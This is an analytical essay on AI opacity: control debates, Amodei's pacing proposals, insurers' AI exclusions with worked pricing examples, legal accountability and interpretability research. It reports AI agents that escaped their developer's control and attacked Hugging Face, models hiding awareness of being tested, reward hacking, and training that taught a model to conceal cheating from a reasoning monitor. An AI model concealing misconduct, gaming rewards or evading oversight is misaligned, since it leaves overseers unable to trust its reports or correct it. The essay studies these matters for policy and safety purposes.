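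Unlike Andreessen Horowitz, the essay does not claim that anyone can explain what the numbers mean. Its use of "white box" is also reasonable, since software engineers call testing white-box when the tester can see the code. The essay establishes that a network is not secret from its developer, who can copy it, rerun it on the same input and alter any part of it. These are advantages over investigating a human suspect, and courts could make more use of them.

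But a developer can change a number without knowing what the change will do. When the invented lender changed one weight to correct its decision about a fifth applicant, it also reversed its decision about the fourth. Training a large model involves the same risk with more cases than anyone can examine, and it reduces only the errors the developer has found a way to measure.

Soares made a similar objection in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, written after only skimming the essay. He saw "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on in there". He thought having the weights was a reason for hope, but that the slow pace of research undermined that hope. In a longer reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes considered the dispute over the two labels fairly minor. His main worry was that competition between developers could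 lead to disaster even if controlling AI were technically easy.

In the comments on Byrnes's reply, Belrose said the argument applied beyond systems like today's language models, to any system whose internals developers adjust directly instead of just offering it incentives or careful instructions. That makes the claim about control quite broad, and OpenAI's experience in July 2026 is some evidence against it. The company could read and change every weight in the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of them. One incident doesn't refute an estimate about global takeover, but this one does show that access to the weights is little protection when nobody is watching what the system does.

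### What two governments did with the premise

In its May 2024 report on the governance of AI, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee accepted that some models are black boxes and listed the problem among twelve challenges for policymakers. It said that a model's outputs need stronger testing if nobody can follow its reasoning, but it did not conclude that anyone should stop building such models.

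This was the right lesson for most of the systems in earlier disputes, because tests can reveal a biased score or a drug pump that gives overdoses. Tests are less reliable when a system might behave differently when tested. Amodei has compared relying on them in such cases to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The answer may be informative, but it shouldn't be treated as conclusive.

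The Trump administration used the premise that the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems are poorly understood to argue for research. Its AI Action Plan appeared in July 2025, less than two years after Andreessen Horowitz told the previous president that the problem was solved. The plan mostly aims to remove obstacles to AI development, but it also recommends a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to make systems easier to interpret and control. According to the plan, experts know in general how language models work but often cannot explain a particular output, which makes the models hard to predict and therefore difficult to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

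The plan and the 2023 letter therefore describe developers' ignorance in nearly the same terms, but the letter treats it as a reason to hold back systems that might be dangerous, while the plan treats it as an obstacle to using systems the government wants. Research could serve both purposes, but if it went slowly, only the letter would have developers wait for an answer before building the next system.

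### Amodei's race

Few executives have emphasized this ignorance as much as Amodei did in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that people outside the field are right to be alarmed that developers do not understand the systems they build, and he traced many of AI's risks to this lack of understanding. He argued that developers cannot rule out that a model will deceive them, because they cannot see its reasons, and that they can find ways of tricking a model into giving dangerous information only by trial and error. He also called opacity a legal barrier in mortgage lending, but it is one only when a lender cannot identify the main reasons for a model's decisions.

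Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to know nothing about how such systems worked. He did not propose to stop building them, but wanted more research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips. He argued that if the controls gave democracies a lead of one or two years over China, democracies could use part of that time to understand their models. He opposed a law requiring companies to examine their models' internals, because the methods were too undeveloped for anyone to say what it should require.

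His dates did not fit together comfortably. He was willing to bet that within five to ten years researchers would have a reliable way to diagnose a model's problems from the inside, which could mean as late as 2035. A two-year lead would cover the gap only if they finished early. Anthropic's own target, to detect most problems reliably by 2027, was much more optimistic. (What researchers can now find inside a model is a separate matter.)

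Amodei pointed out in the same essay that opacity also makes the evidence for a halt harder to collect. Nobody had caught a model "red-handed" with deceitful thoughts in realistic conditions, partly because nobody could read its thoughts. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) criticised people who had called for extreme measures in 2023 and 2024 without evidence to justify them. That criticism is hard to reconcile with his earlier point that opacity makes such evidence difficult to obtain. Defendants who wanted to inspect breath-testing software met the same difficulty when courts asked them to show an error before they could look for one. A model's behaviour can still provide evidence when its thoughts can't, and much more of this evidence was available by the summer of 2026.

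### Slowing down in 2026

That September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he thought a more capable group of agents could have turned into a catastrophe. Lack of understanding is part of the first reason, but he had described it just as starkly in 2025 without asking anyone to slow down, so the new elements in his argument were the speed of development and the attack.

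He still thought the 2023 pause would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone. Studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. The criticism is fair if a pause is meant for research on the models themselves, but less fair to the letter's request for auditors and regulators, who might have been ready by 2026 if governments had started earlier.

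According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei proposed four uses for the extra time: research into models' inner workings, better day-to-day operations, better training and better tests. Ball objects that all four produce knowledge that stays inside the company. If so, secrecy could replace complexity as the reason customers and courts don't know why a model behaved as it did, even though the company's staff would know. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would reduce that risk, provided the evaluators can publish what they find.

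In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that the danger of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. His five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. None of them separately requires developers to understand a model before building the next one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserted, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

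Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the 2023 letter, thinks that developers who don't understand their models should stop. He compares them to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who has no idea where the edge is, and who should stop the car, not just slow from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he decided that even 50 overstated how much Anthropic would slow down. The company had promised only that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. Two weeks is too short to explain a neural network. But the comparison assumes that the driver knows there is a canyon nearby, which people who doubt the danger dispute. Fog also lifts by itself, whereas developers who stop will understand their models better only if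 they use the time to study them.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplies more of the missing steps. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. He believes that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. If China refused a deal and seemed determined to race, he would restart development, as slowly as possible without falling behind. His case for a pause therefore depends on forecasts about research and diplomacy, and he would give it up if the diplomacy failed in this way, however little anyone understood the models.

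Paul Christiano, the OpenAI board member whose warning Florida quoted to a court, wants a pause for a different reason. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argued that labs should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligent system, and the labs would then find it too risky to slow down if their own models started to go wrong. That argument would apply equally to a model whose makers understood every weight, because a thief could copy it just as easily.

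## Insurers' refusal to cover AI

If no insurer will pay for the harm AI does, businesses may stop using it even if no government tells them to. Since late 2025, American insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and some in the industry say language models are too much of a black box to insure.

### The requests of November 2025

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to approve new exclusions for AI. An exclusion is a clause that lists losses a policy does not cover. Lawsuits over false statements from chatbots and AI search summaries had helped to alarm the industry. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that Mosaic, a specialist insurer, told the newspaper that the outputs of large language models were too unpredictable for traditional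 underwriting, the work of deciding which risks to accept and at what price. Mosaic called the models "a black box". It sold cover for some software that uses AI, but would not insure models like the one behind ChatGPT.

Mosaic's remark combines complexity with unpredictability, but only unpredictability directly affects an insurer's prices. An underwriter has to estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be, and can often do that without explaining individual losses.

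Berkley's exclusion was the broadest and would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products and services that incorporate it. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Berkley wrote it for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. It also applies when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else used AI to produce content. For example, an architect who relied on a supplier's report, not knowing that a chatbot had written part of it, might lose cover for the resulting mistake.

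Berkley's exclusion may include the word "alleged" because of the burden of proof. In American courts, an insurer that relies on an exclusion generally has to prove that it applies, and the insurer could fail to do so if nobody can tell whether a network or an employee caused the loss. Berkley's wording lets the insurer point to what the claimant's lawyers wrote in the complaint.

The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase. But AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its AI exclusions and only wanted the option to use them.

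### Standard forms and state approvals

Since January 2026, insurers have not needed to write their own exclusions. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, publishes standard wording that many American insurers use. It now offers three optional forms for commercial general liability insurance, which businesses buy mainly to cover claims by outsiders they have harmed:

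| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the cover for products and completed work |

The exclusion forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses". A neural network in a hospital drug pump writes no text, but the pump maker's insurer might argue that a dose is a response. Courts usually read unclear exclusions against the insurer, so the argument might fail, but the maker would not know whether it was covered until after a patient had sued.

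State regulators have approved most of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage. In April 2026, The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage* put the approval rate at more than 80 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland had approved the most requests.

Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an article from a trade association for insurance agents, reports that regulators had approved just over 41 percent of generative AI exclusions and rejected fewer than 1 percent. The figures cover January 1 to April 21 and come from Insuraviews, a firm that collects insurers' filings from every state. If the remaining filings were still pending, regulators had approved more than 97 percent of those they had decided. They rejected the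 few others for overly broad wording, missing definitions, a refusal to pay for the policyholder's legal defence, or conflict with new state laws on AI.

Insurers may not use a form that has been approved. They often file wording so that it is available, then apply it only to some customers. In July, Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were using them. He defended exclusions by arguing that, without them, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". That argument is fair for a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer customers, because an exclusion lets the bakery keep its cover for people who slip on the floor.

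By October, two of the industry's largest companies were taking different positions. Chubb had won approval for exclusions. Its chief executive, Evan Greenberg, told analysts that he could imagine a combination of clearer wording, exclusions and separate AI policies (Hemenway 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). He also expected certification standards that would help underwriters tell careful companies from careless ones.

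John Doyle, chief executive of Marsh, a broker that helps businesses buy insurance, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and said there had been very few claims so far. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) also quotes Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business. Studer thinks AI is often one part of a familiar risk, and that nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. Marsh has an interest in saying this because its clients want cover, but the difficulty is real. If a nurse's typing error, a worn valve and a network all contributed to an overdose, an AI exclusion would leave the hospital disputing causation with its insurer after disputing it with the patient.

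### What shared failure does to the price

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss during the year. On average, it will pay out $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, meaning that one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely, the total will fall between $80 million and $120 million in about 19 years out of 20.

Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault that would harm all of them at once. Each customer still has a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss, and the average total loss is still $100 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining year it owes $10 billion.

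The insurer must be able to pay in a bad year. Say that it wants to be ready for $130 million of independent losses, or for the full $10 billion if the losses come together. Premiums supply part of this money and investors supply the rest, for which they want a return of 5 percent a year. Leaving out staff costs and interest, the premiums must cover the average loss plus the investors' return:

| | Independent losses | One shared fault |
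|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Money needed for a bad year | $130 million | $10 billion |
| Investors' share of that money | $29 million | $9.43 billion |
| Their 5 percent return | $1.4 million | $471 million |
| Premium per policy | about $10,100 | about $57,100 |

Cover costs nearly six times as much in the second case, although no customer is more likely to suffer a loss. Many customers would refuse to pay $57,100 to insure against an average loss of $10,000. The insurer in this example knows the exact chance and size of every loss, so shared failure is enough to ruin the market even without opacity.

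Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's faulty AI agent, but not an error by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Tom's Hardware also reports that Chubb has agreed to cover some AI incidents, but not any event that could cause widespread losses simultaneously.

Well-understood technology can produce the same problem. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares AI with the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. A faulty update to ordinary security software crashed computers around the world, and engineers could explain why. The paper also discusses nuclear power. Physicists understood reactors far better than anyone understands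 a large language model, but private insurers still would not cover nuclear power at a price the utilities could afford, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which put federal money behind the private cover.

Insurers also cover many risks that nobody can explain. Life insurers set premiums from tables of past deaths long before doctors understood most diseases, and malpractice insurers cover surgeons without being able to observe how they think. Some insurers treat AI the same way. Under a policy that the German company Munich Re has sold since 2018, the insurer and the customer agree on a target for a model's accuracy or error rate, and Munich Re pays if the model misses it, even if neither of them knows why.

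### Where opacity still matters

Mosaic's objection is stronger when one fault would cause a loss for every customer, because the insurer can then learn very little from experience. Suppose an insurer with 10,000 customers guesses that the yearly chance of a loss is 1 percent, when it is really 3 percent. If losses are independent, about 300 customers claim in the first year instead of 100, and the insurer can correct its price at renewal. If one fault would hit everyone, the chance of ten years without a claim is 90 percent at a yearly risk of 1 percent and 74 percent at 3 percent, so such a record would hardly help the insurer tell which figure is right.

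An insurer in that position has to estimate the risk some other way, such as by examining the model, and the model's complexity makes that examination harder. So opacity is a poor reason to refuse cover for scattered mistakes, but a better one to refuse cover for a failure of the underlying model. Berkley's exclusion applies to both, so the danger of a shared failure cannot justify its full breadth. A clause like Chubb's fits that danger much more closely.

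CSIS considers the most fundamental gap in insurers' knowledge to be that they often do not know which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether anyone checks the results. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, the Lloyd's Market Association found that insurers collected little information about customers' use of AI. An insurer that doesn't know which of its customers share a model cannot calculate how much one fault in that model would cost it. But the customers know which products they bought, so this ignorance is much closer to secrecy than to complexity, and sometimes the insurer has not asked.

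The paper relies on a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, which tested generative AI against nine traditional criteria for an insurable risk. AI failed three outright, including the maximum possible loss and the gap between what the customer and the insurer know. CSIS identifies the third as the frequency of losses in one passage and as their average size in another.

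Its evidence on the average size of losses is weak. It says the same kind of failure, a system confidently producing false content, has cost from C$812 for Air Canada to $1.5 billion for Anthropic. But Anthropic paid that sum to settle a copyright claim over books it had copied. Another example, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, was a fraud by criminals who used a fake video of an executive. Insurers would normally price a wrong answer, a copyright claim and a fraud separately, so the range is of little use for estimating losses from any one of them.

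### Conditions instead of exclusions

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, argues that insurers should demand good practice from their customers instead of excluding AI. The site notes that the views are the authors' own. Companies that apply for cyber insurance already fill in long questionnaires about their security, and those with better safeguards pay less. Insurers could similarly ask for data checks, bias tests, monitoring and an incident plan, using existing guidance such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

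The article warns insurers to remember 2008, when several of them lost heavily after guaranteeing investments based on risky mortgages. It says they could not properly assess the "black-box nature" of these products. That history supports exclusions at least as well as it supports the article's proposal, since the insurers erred by covering something they did not understand. It is also another case of shared failure, because house prices fell across the country and the guarantees came due at the same time.

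Cyber insurance is a less encouraging model than the article suggests. CSIS cites a 2025 study in which the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers had largely failed to improve security. The insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow requirements and enforced them unevenly. They may also have helped finance the criminals by reimbursing ransoms.

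CSIS agrees that insurers should set conditions, but thinks they first need better information. It makes four recommendations:

- NIST should run a database of AI incidents, modelled on the confidential reporting system in aviation.
- State and federal officials should work together on exclusions before insurers write a second generation of them.
- Congress should prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that strike many policyholders at once.
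- Governments should license independent organisations to check companies' AI practices against standards that an auditor can apply.

The database and the outside checks would help an insurer tell careful customers from careless ones, but they would do less to limit losses from a fault in a model that many customers share. If half of the 10,000 customers had staff who caught the faulty model's errors in time, the insurer's worst loss would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, which is still far too much. Only the backstop would cover the rest, and it would make taxpayers carry a risk that AI companies and their customers had created. Congress could charge for that protection, but it would have the same difficulty setting the price.

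### Regulation by refusal

Insurers have long made rules that public authorities later adopted. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and states and cities still write its model codes into law. CSIS argues that insurers are now becoming the most important regulators of AI in practice, because many businesses treat an activity they cannot insure as forbidden.

Insurers' refusal to cover AI could keep neural networks out of products through contracts, without a vote by any legislature or proof that a particular network is dangerous. For example, a hospital may refuse to buy drug pumps from any company without liability insurance. If the pump maker's insurer adds an AI exclusion at renewal, the maker has to find separate cover, remove the network from the pump or lose the sale.

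Separate cover for AI exists, but PYMNTS reports limits of only $2 million to $50 million. Some insurers have also begun to set conditions, and underwriters at Beazley now ask how applicants govern their use of AI. A customer without cover usually cannot recover its losses from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms, for instance, generally limit its liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

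Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* argues that refusing to insure AI has an advantage, because it gives the industry a reason to develop clearer safety standards. This is plausible for large companies, which must pay for their own mistakes if nobody insures them. It is much less plausible for small ones. A company with $200,000 in assets that causes a $1 million injury can lose only the $200,000, so it has less reason to spend money on care. A blanket exclusion also treats a company that tests its AI thoroughly the same as one that does no testing, whereas an insurer that sets conditions can charge the first company less.

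The evidence doesn't show that insurers already decide what American businesses may do with AI. More than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, but nobody has published a count of the policies that contain one, or of the companies that gave up AI because of it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to adopt some version of the exclusions quickly, but thought some would see an opportunity and charge extra for the risk instead. Exclusions for AI agents may come next. Verisk confirmed on July 10, 2026, that it was drafting them, 11 days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

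Exclusions could also weaken laws that make it easier for injured people to win lawsuits. A presumption of defect does little to help a patient injured by a medical pump if the manufacturer's insurance excludes AI and the company cannot pay her from its own funds. The proposal to treat AI systems as "electronic persons" raised the same practical problem, because the liable party might have been unable to pay.

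## What can be established about a system no one fully understands

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that people build every system for some purpose and that somebody decides it is good enough to use. Other people can ask for the reasons behind that decision, however complicated the system is. This is the most direct challenge to the assumption, made in most arguments about black boxes, that courts and regulators have little to go on if nobody fully understands a system.

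Kroll calls it a category error to treat a system as purely a black box, because responsibility belongs to the people who designed, built and used it. Investigators can study the design process, including what the developers wanted, which alternatives they rejected and what they tested. They can also study the system's inputs, outputs and effects on people, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.

In one of Kroll's examples, a credit model learns that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes. A lender can see the problem without tracing the model's calculations, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and applicants could easily dress up. A lender that checked properly would reject the model. Kroll calls it malpractice to use inadequate technology, or to fail to make a system's results reproducible when they should be.

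He is right that no system is wholly inscrutable, but he goes too far in attributing inscrutability to power relations rather than technical complexity. He points out that aircraft systems are complex and still come with robust guarantees. But aircraft engineers decide what each part does, whereas the developers of a neural network decide how it learns but not what it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. A company with nothing to hide may still not know why its network gave a particular answer. How much this matters depends on what someone needs to find out.

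### A rejected job applicant

Suppose an employer uses a neural network to screen 2,000 applications for accounting jobs. The network gives each CV a score out of 100, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70. A woman with ten years' experience and a two-year career gap scores 64 and gets no interview. She sues, and the court orders the employer and the vendor to hand over their records. Without reading any of the network's weights, her lawyers might find the following:

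| What they examine | What they find |
|---|---|
| Training data | Past hiring decisions by managers who often rejected people with career gaps |
| Tests before release | The vendor measured how often the network agreed with managers, but did not compare men with women |
| Known failures | Two earlier customers complained that it marked down people returning from parental leave |
| Logs | Her CV, her score, the cutoff and the version of the network |
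| Results by group | 200 of 1,000 men got interviews (20 percent), and 120 of 1,000 women (12 percent) |
| Approval | A product manager released the current version after reading the complaints, and the employer's head of recruitment chose the cutoff |

An expert can then run her CV through the same version of the network. Changing her name to a man's leaves the score at 64, but filling the gap raises it to 73. The gap is therefore why she didn't get the interview. The women's interview rate is also only 60 percent of the men's. In 1978, American agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 80 percent as a sign of possible discrimination.

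Error rates are harder to establish than interview rates, because the employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done in the job. Recruiters could read a random sample of 100 rejected CVs from each sex, without seeing names or scores. If they would have interviewed 15 of the women and 5 of the men, the network is probably rejecting more good candidates among the women. But this only compares the network's decisions with those of recruiters, who may also count career gaps against candidates.

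Some things would remain unknown:

- why the network marks down career gaps, since it may have copied the managers' prejudice or linked gaps to something else, such as out-of-date software skills
- whether some combination of details that nobody thought to test also counts against women
- how the network would score a CV unlike any in the tests

The applicant can probably win without knowing why the network marks down CVs with gaps, because a claim that a hiring practice falls more heavily on women does not depend on how the practice arose. The vendor needs to know more if it wants to fix the network, because training it to ignore gaps might leave it marking down the same women for some other detail of their CVs.

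### Who is responsible for which part

The vendor might reply that its manual told employers to review CVs with career gaps by hand, so the rejection was the employer's fault. Selbst and colleagues explain how a product's design can build in this kind of division of responsibility. Computer scientists use "abstraction" to mean describing a component only by how it turns inputs into outputs, as engineers once proposed to do with the transistor. Nobody could build large systems without it, but whoever defines the inputs also makes a claim about who is to blame when something goes wrong.

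They illustrate this with a coffee machine. If its specification calls for filtered water, bad coffee made with tap water is the user's fault, but if it specifies only "water", the manufacturer may be to blame. The manual's instruction about career gaps is like the specification for filtered water. A court does not have to accept the instruction, and can ask why the vendor did not make the software set those CVs aside automatically.

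Selbst and colleagues argue that courts already examine design choices when the legal question is plainly about design, as in product liability and in copyright disputes over retransmitted television. They conclude that judges can do the same in cases about discrimination, negligence or sentencing, but mostly do not because the design does not seem relevant.

That argument is convincing about what judges can do, but somebody has to pay for the experts. A lawyer may advance the cost for a client with a serious injury and a large claim, but a person who was denied one interview has a much smaller claim and may never find a lawyer. Many rejected applicants also don't know that software read their CVs.

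Even if the vendor published its weights, its test results and both complaints, women would go on losing interviews unless a regulator or court acted on this information. The Knight Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* quotes Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who wrote that "transparency alone cannot create accountable systems". Kroll accepts this, and notes that audit data often has no effect because the authorities do nothing with it.

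The Knight Institute's essay also objects that an earlier article by Kroll and several colleagues would let developers count as accountable just by explaining their procedures and how these serve a policy, without disclosing much or giving the public any say. The objection also applies to Kroll's 2018 argument, though less strongly, because he wants outsiders to be able to ask whether the developers chose the right goal.

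Pamuk goes further in *Beyond Transparency*, arguing that governments should justify a whole decision system to the public, by standards set through politics. Telling someone what would have changed a decision can help that person while leaving the system as it is. Our applicant could fill the gap in her CV with freelance work, but the employer would go on rejecting other women for the same reason. Pamuk is writing about governments, but the point applies equally to a large employer.

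### How much researchers can read

Interpretability researchers try to answer the questions that the applicant's lawyers could not, by explaining a network's behaviour from its internal workings. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published an unusually detailed example. They traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only part of the computation.

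A more recent method turns a network's activations, the values its units take while it processes an input, into readable text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The method trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The reconstruction can be accurate only if the description contains much of the activation's information. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

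The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so a description could be fluent but wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. An expert witness who relied on such a description would have to do the same.

Other researchers look for a single warning sign rather than trying to explain the whole network. The interpretability company Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating at the task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) reports that simple detectors called probes can pick up this signal while the model is working. Such a probe could be useful even if nobody can explain how the model came to cheat.

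The most optimistic results concern neurons, the units inside a network. Many researchers had given up on interpreting them one at a time because a single neuron could respond to things as different as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they misread this evidence and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons can be described concisely and their behaviour predicted.

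Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron responded to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it contributed the name "John". In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

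If these findings hold up, they remove a major obstacle, but understanding the neurons is not enough to understand the decision. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In the invented lender's network, anyone could describe both hidden units exactly, but whether a loan counted against an applicant still depended on how the units combined.

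Barez and colleagues surveyed the field in November 2026 and concluded that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do and mostly scale poorly. With many of these methods, researchers study a simpler stand-in that they have trained to imitate part of the network. The stand-in may produce the same outputs in a different way, as the lender's two networks did for the first four applicants. Explanations of even small networks have needed correcting. One team explained how networks had learned to solve a type of algebra problem, another called that explanation incomplete, and a third found both teams' explanations incomplete.

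The survey therefore recommends that researchers report how much of a model they examined. If they search 30 percent of a network's computations and find no mechanism for deception, there may still be one in the other 70 percent. Courts could apply the same rule to expert witnesses. An expert who testifies that the hiring network does not use an applicant's sex should say which parts of the network she examined and what she is likely to have missed.

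Interpretability teams at two leading companies have scaled back their ambitions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from the long-term aim of fully understanding networks towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. The teams don't think the research has failed, but they would not have changed course if the black box problem had already been solved.

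### When written reasoning stops being informative

The reasoning that many language models write out before they answer is much easier to read. This text is useful evidence only if it reflects what the model is doing, and training can weaken that connection. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for cheating also affected the model's written reasoning.

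Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from a run that put pressure on a model's reasoning. Over the run, terms associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of its cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model went on mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

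To see what this would do to a monitor, suppose the model cheated 1,000 times at the start, and that cheating rose in line with the 26 percent:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All cheating | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in its reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

A company that counted only what the model admitted would report a fall of about 10 percent while the problem was getting worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use this run to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A lawyer relying on such transcripts should therefore check both what they contain and how the company trained the model.

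Written reasoning may become less informative even without this mistake. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

### Rules that rely on tests and records

Regulators have mostly written rules that do not depend on understanding a network's inner workings. In 2011, before deep learning was widespread, two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance of this kind on model risk, the danger of losing money through a faulty or misused model. The agencies asked banks to check that a model's design made sense, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it. This work was to include people with enough independence and expertise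 to challenge the developers.

The guidance also dealt with models that banks buy without access to the code. In that case, a bank might have to rely more on comparing the model with others and on changing the inputs to see how the output responds. The second is Ashby's method for a sealed box, and it works whether the vendor is keeping the model's workings secret or does not understand them either.

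The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring. Article 12 requires logging throughout a system's lifetime, and Article 13 requires makers to give users information that includes the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties for hiring systems until December 2027. Once the duties apply, they should make it easier to obtain records like the applicant's log and the vendor's test results, but they won't require anyone to find out why the network marks down career gaps.

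Besides safety frameworks and incident reports, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send such summaries to the state for models they use internally. This is sensible, because the model mainly involved in the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model. The law does not require developers to explain how their models work.

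A weakness of these rules is that the maker usually chooses the tests. The hiring vendor could document in detail how often its network agreed with managers without revealing that the network rejected more women. The banks' independent challengers partly address this, since part of their job is to ask what the developers left out. Pamuk also objects that technical disclosures mostly give power to experts and not to the public. That objection is weaker in a lawsuit, where each side can hire its own expert if it can afford one.

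### Agents without a fixed purpose

Kroll's argument depends on a system having a purpose that people can judge it against. A hiring network has one, but a general-purpose agent may both write letters and look for security flaws, and its developer may never have declared it fit for either task.

The user often decides what a general-purpose system is for. An employer that asks a general-purpose agent to screen CVs has decided that the agent is suitable for hiring, and a court can ask what tests supported that decision. The developer is harder to judge this way because it cannot test every use its customers will think of.

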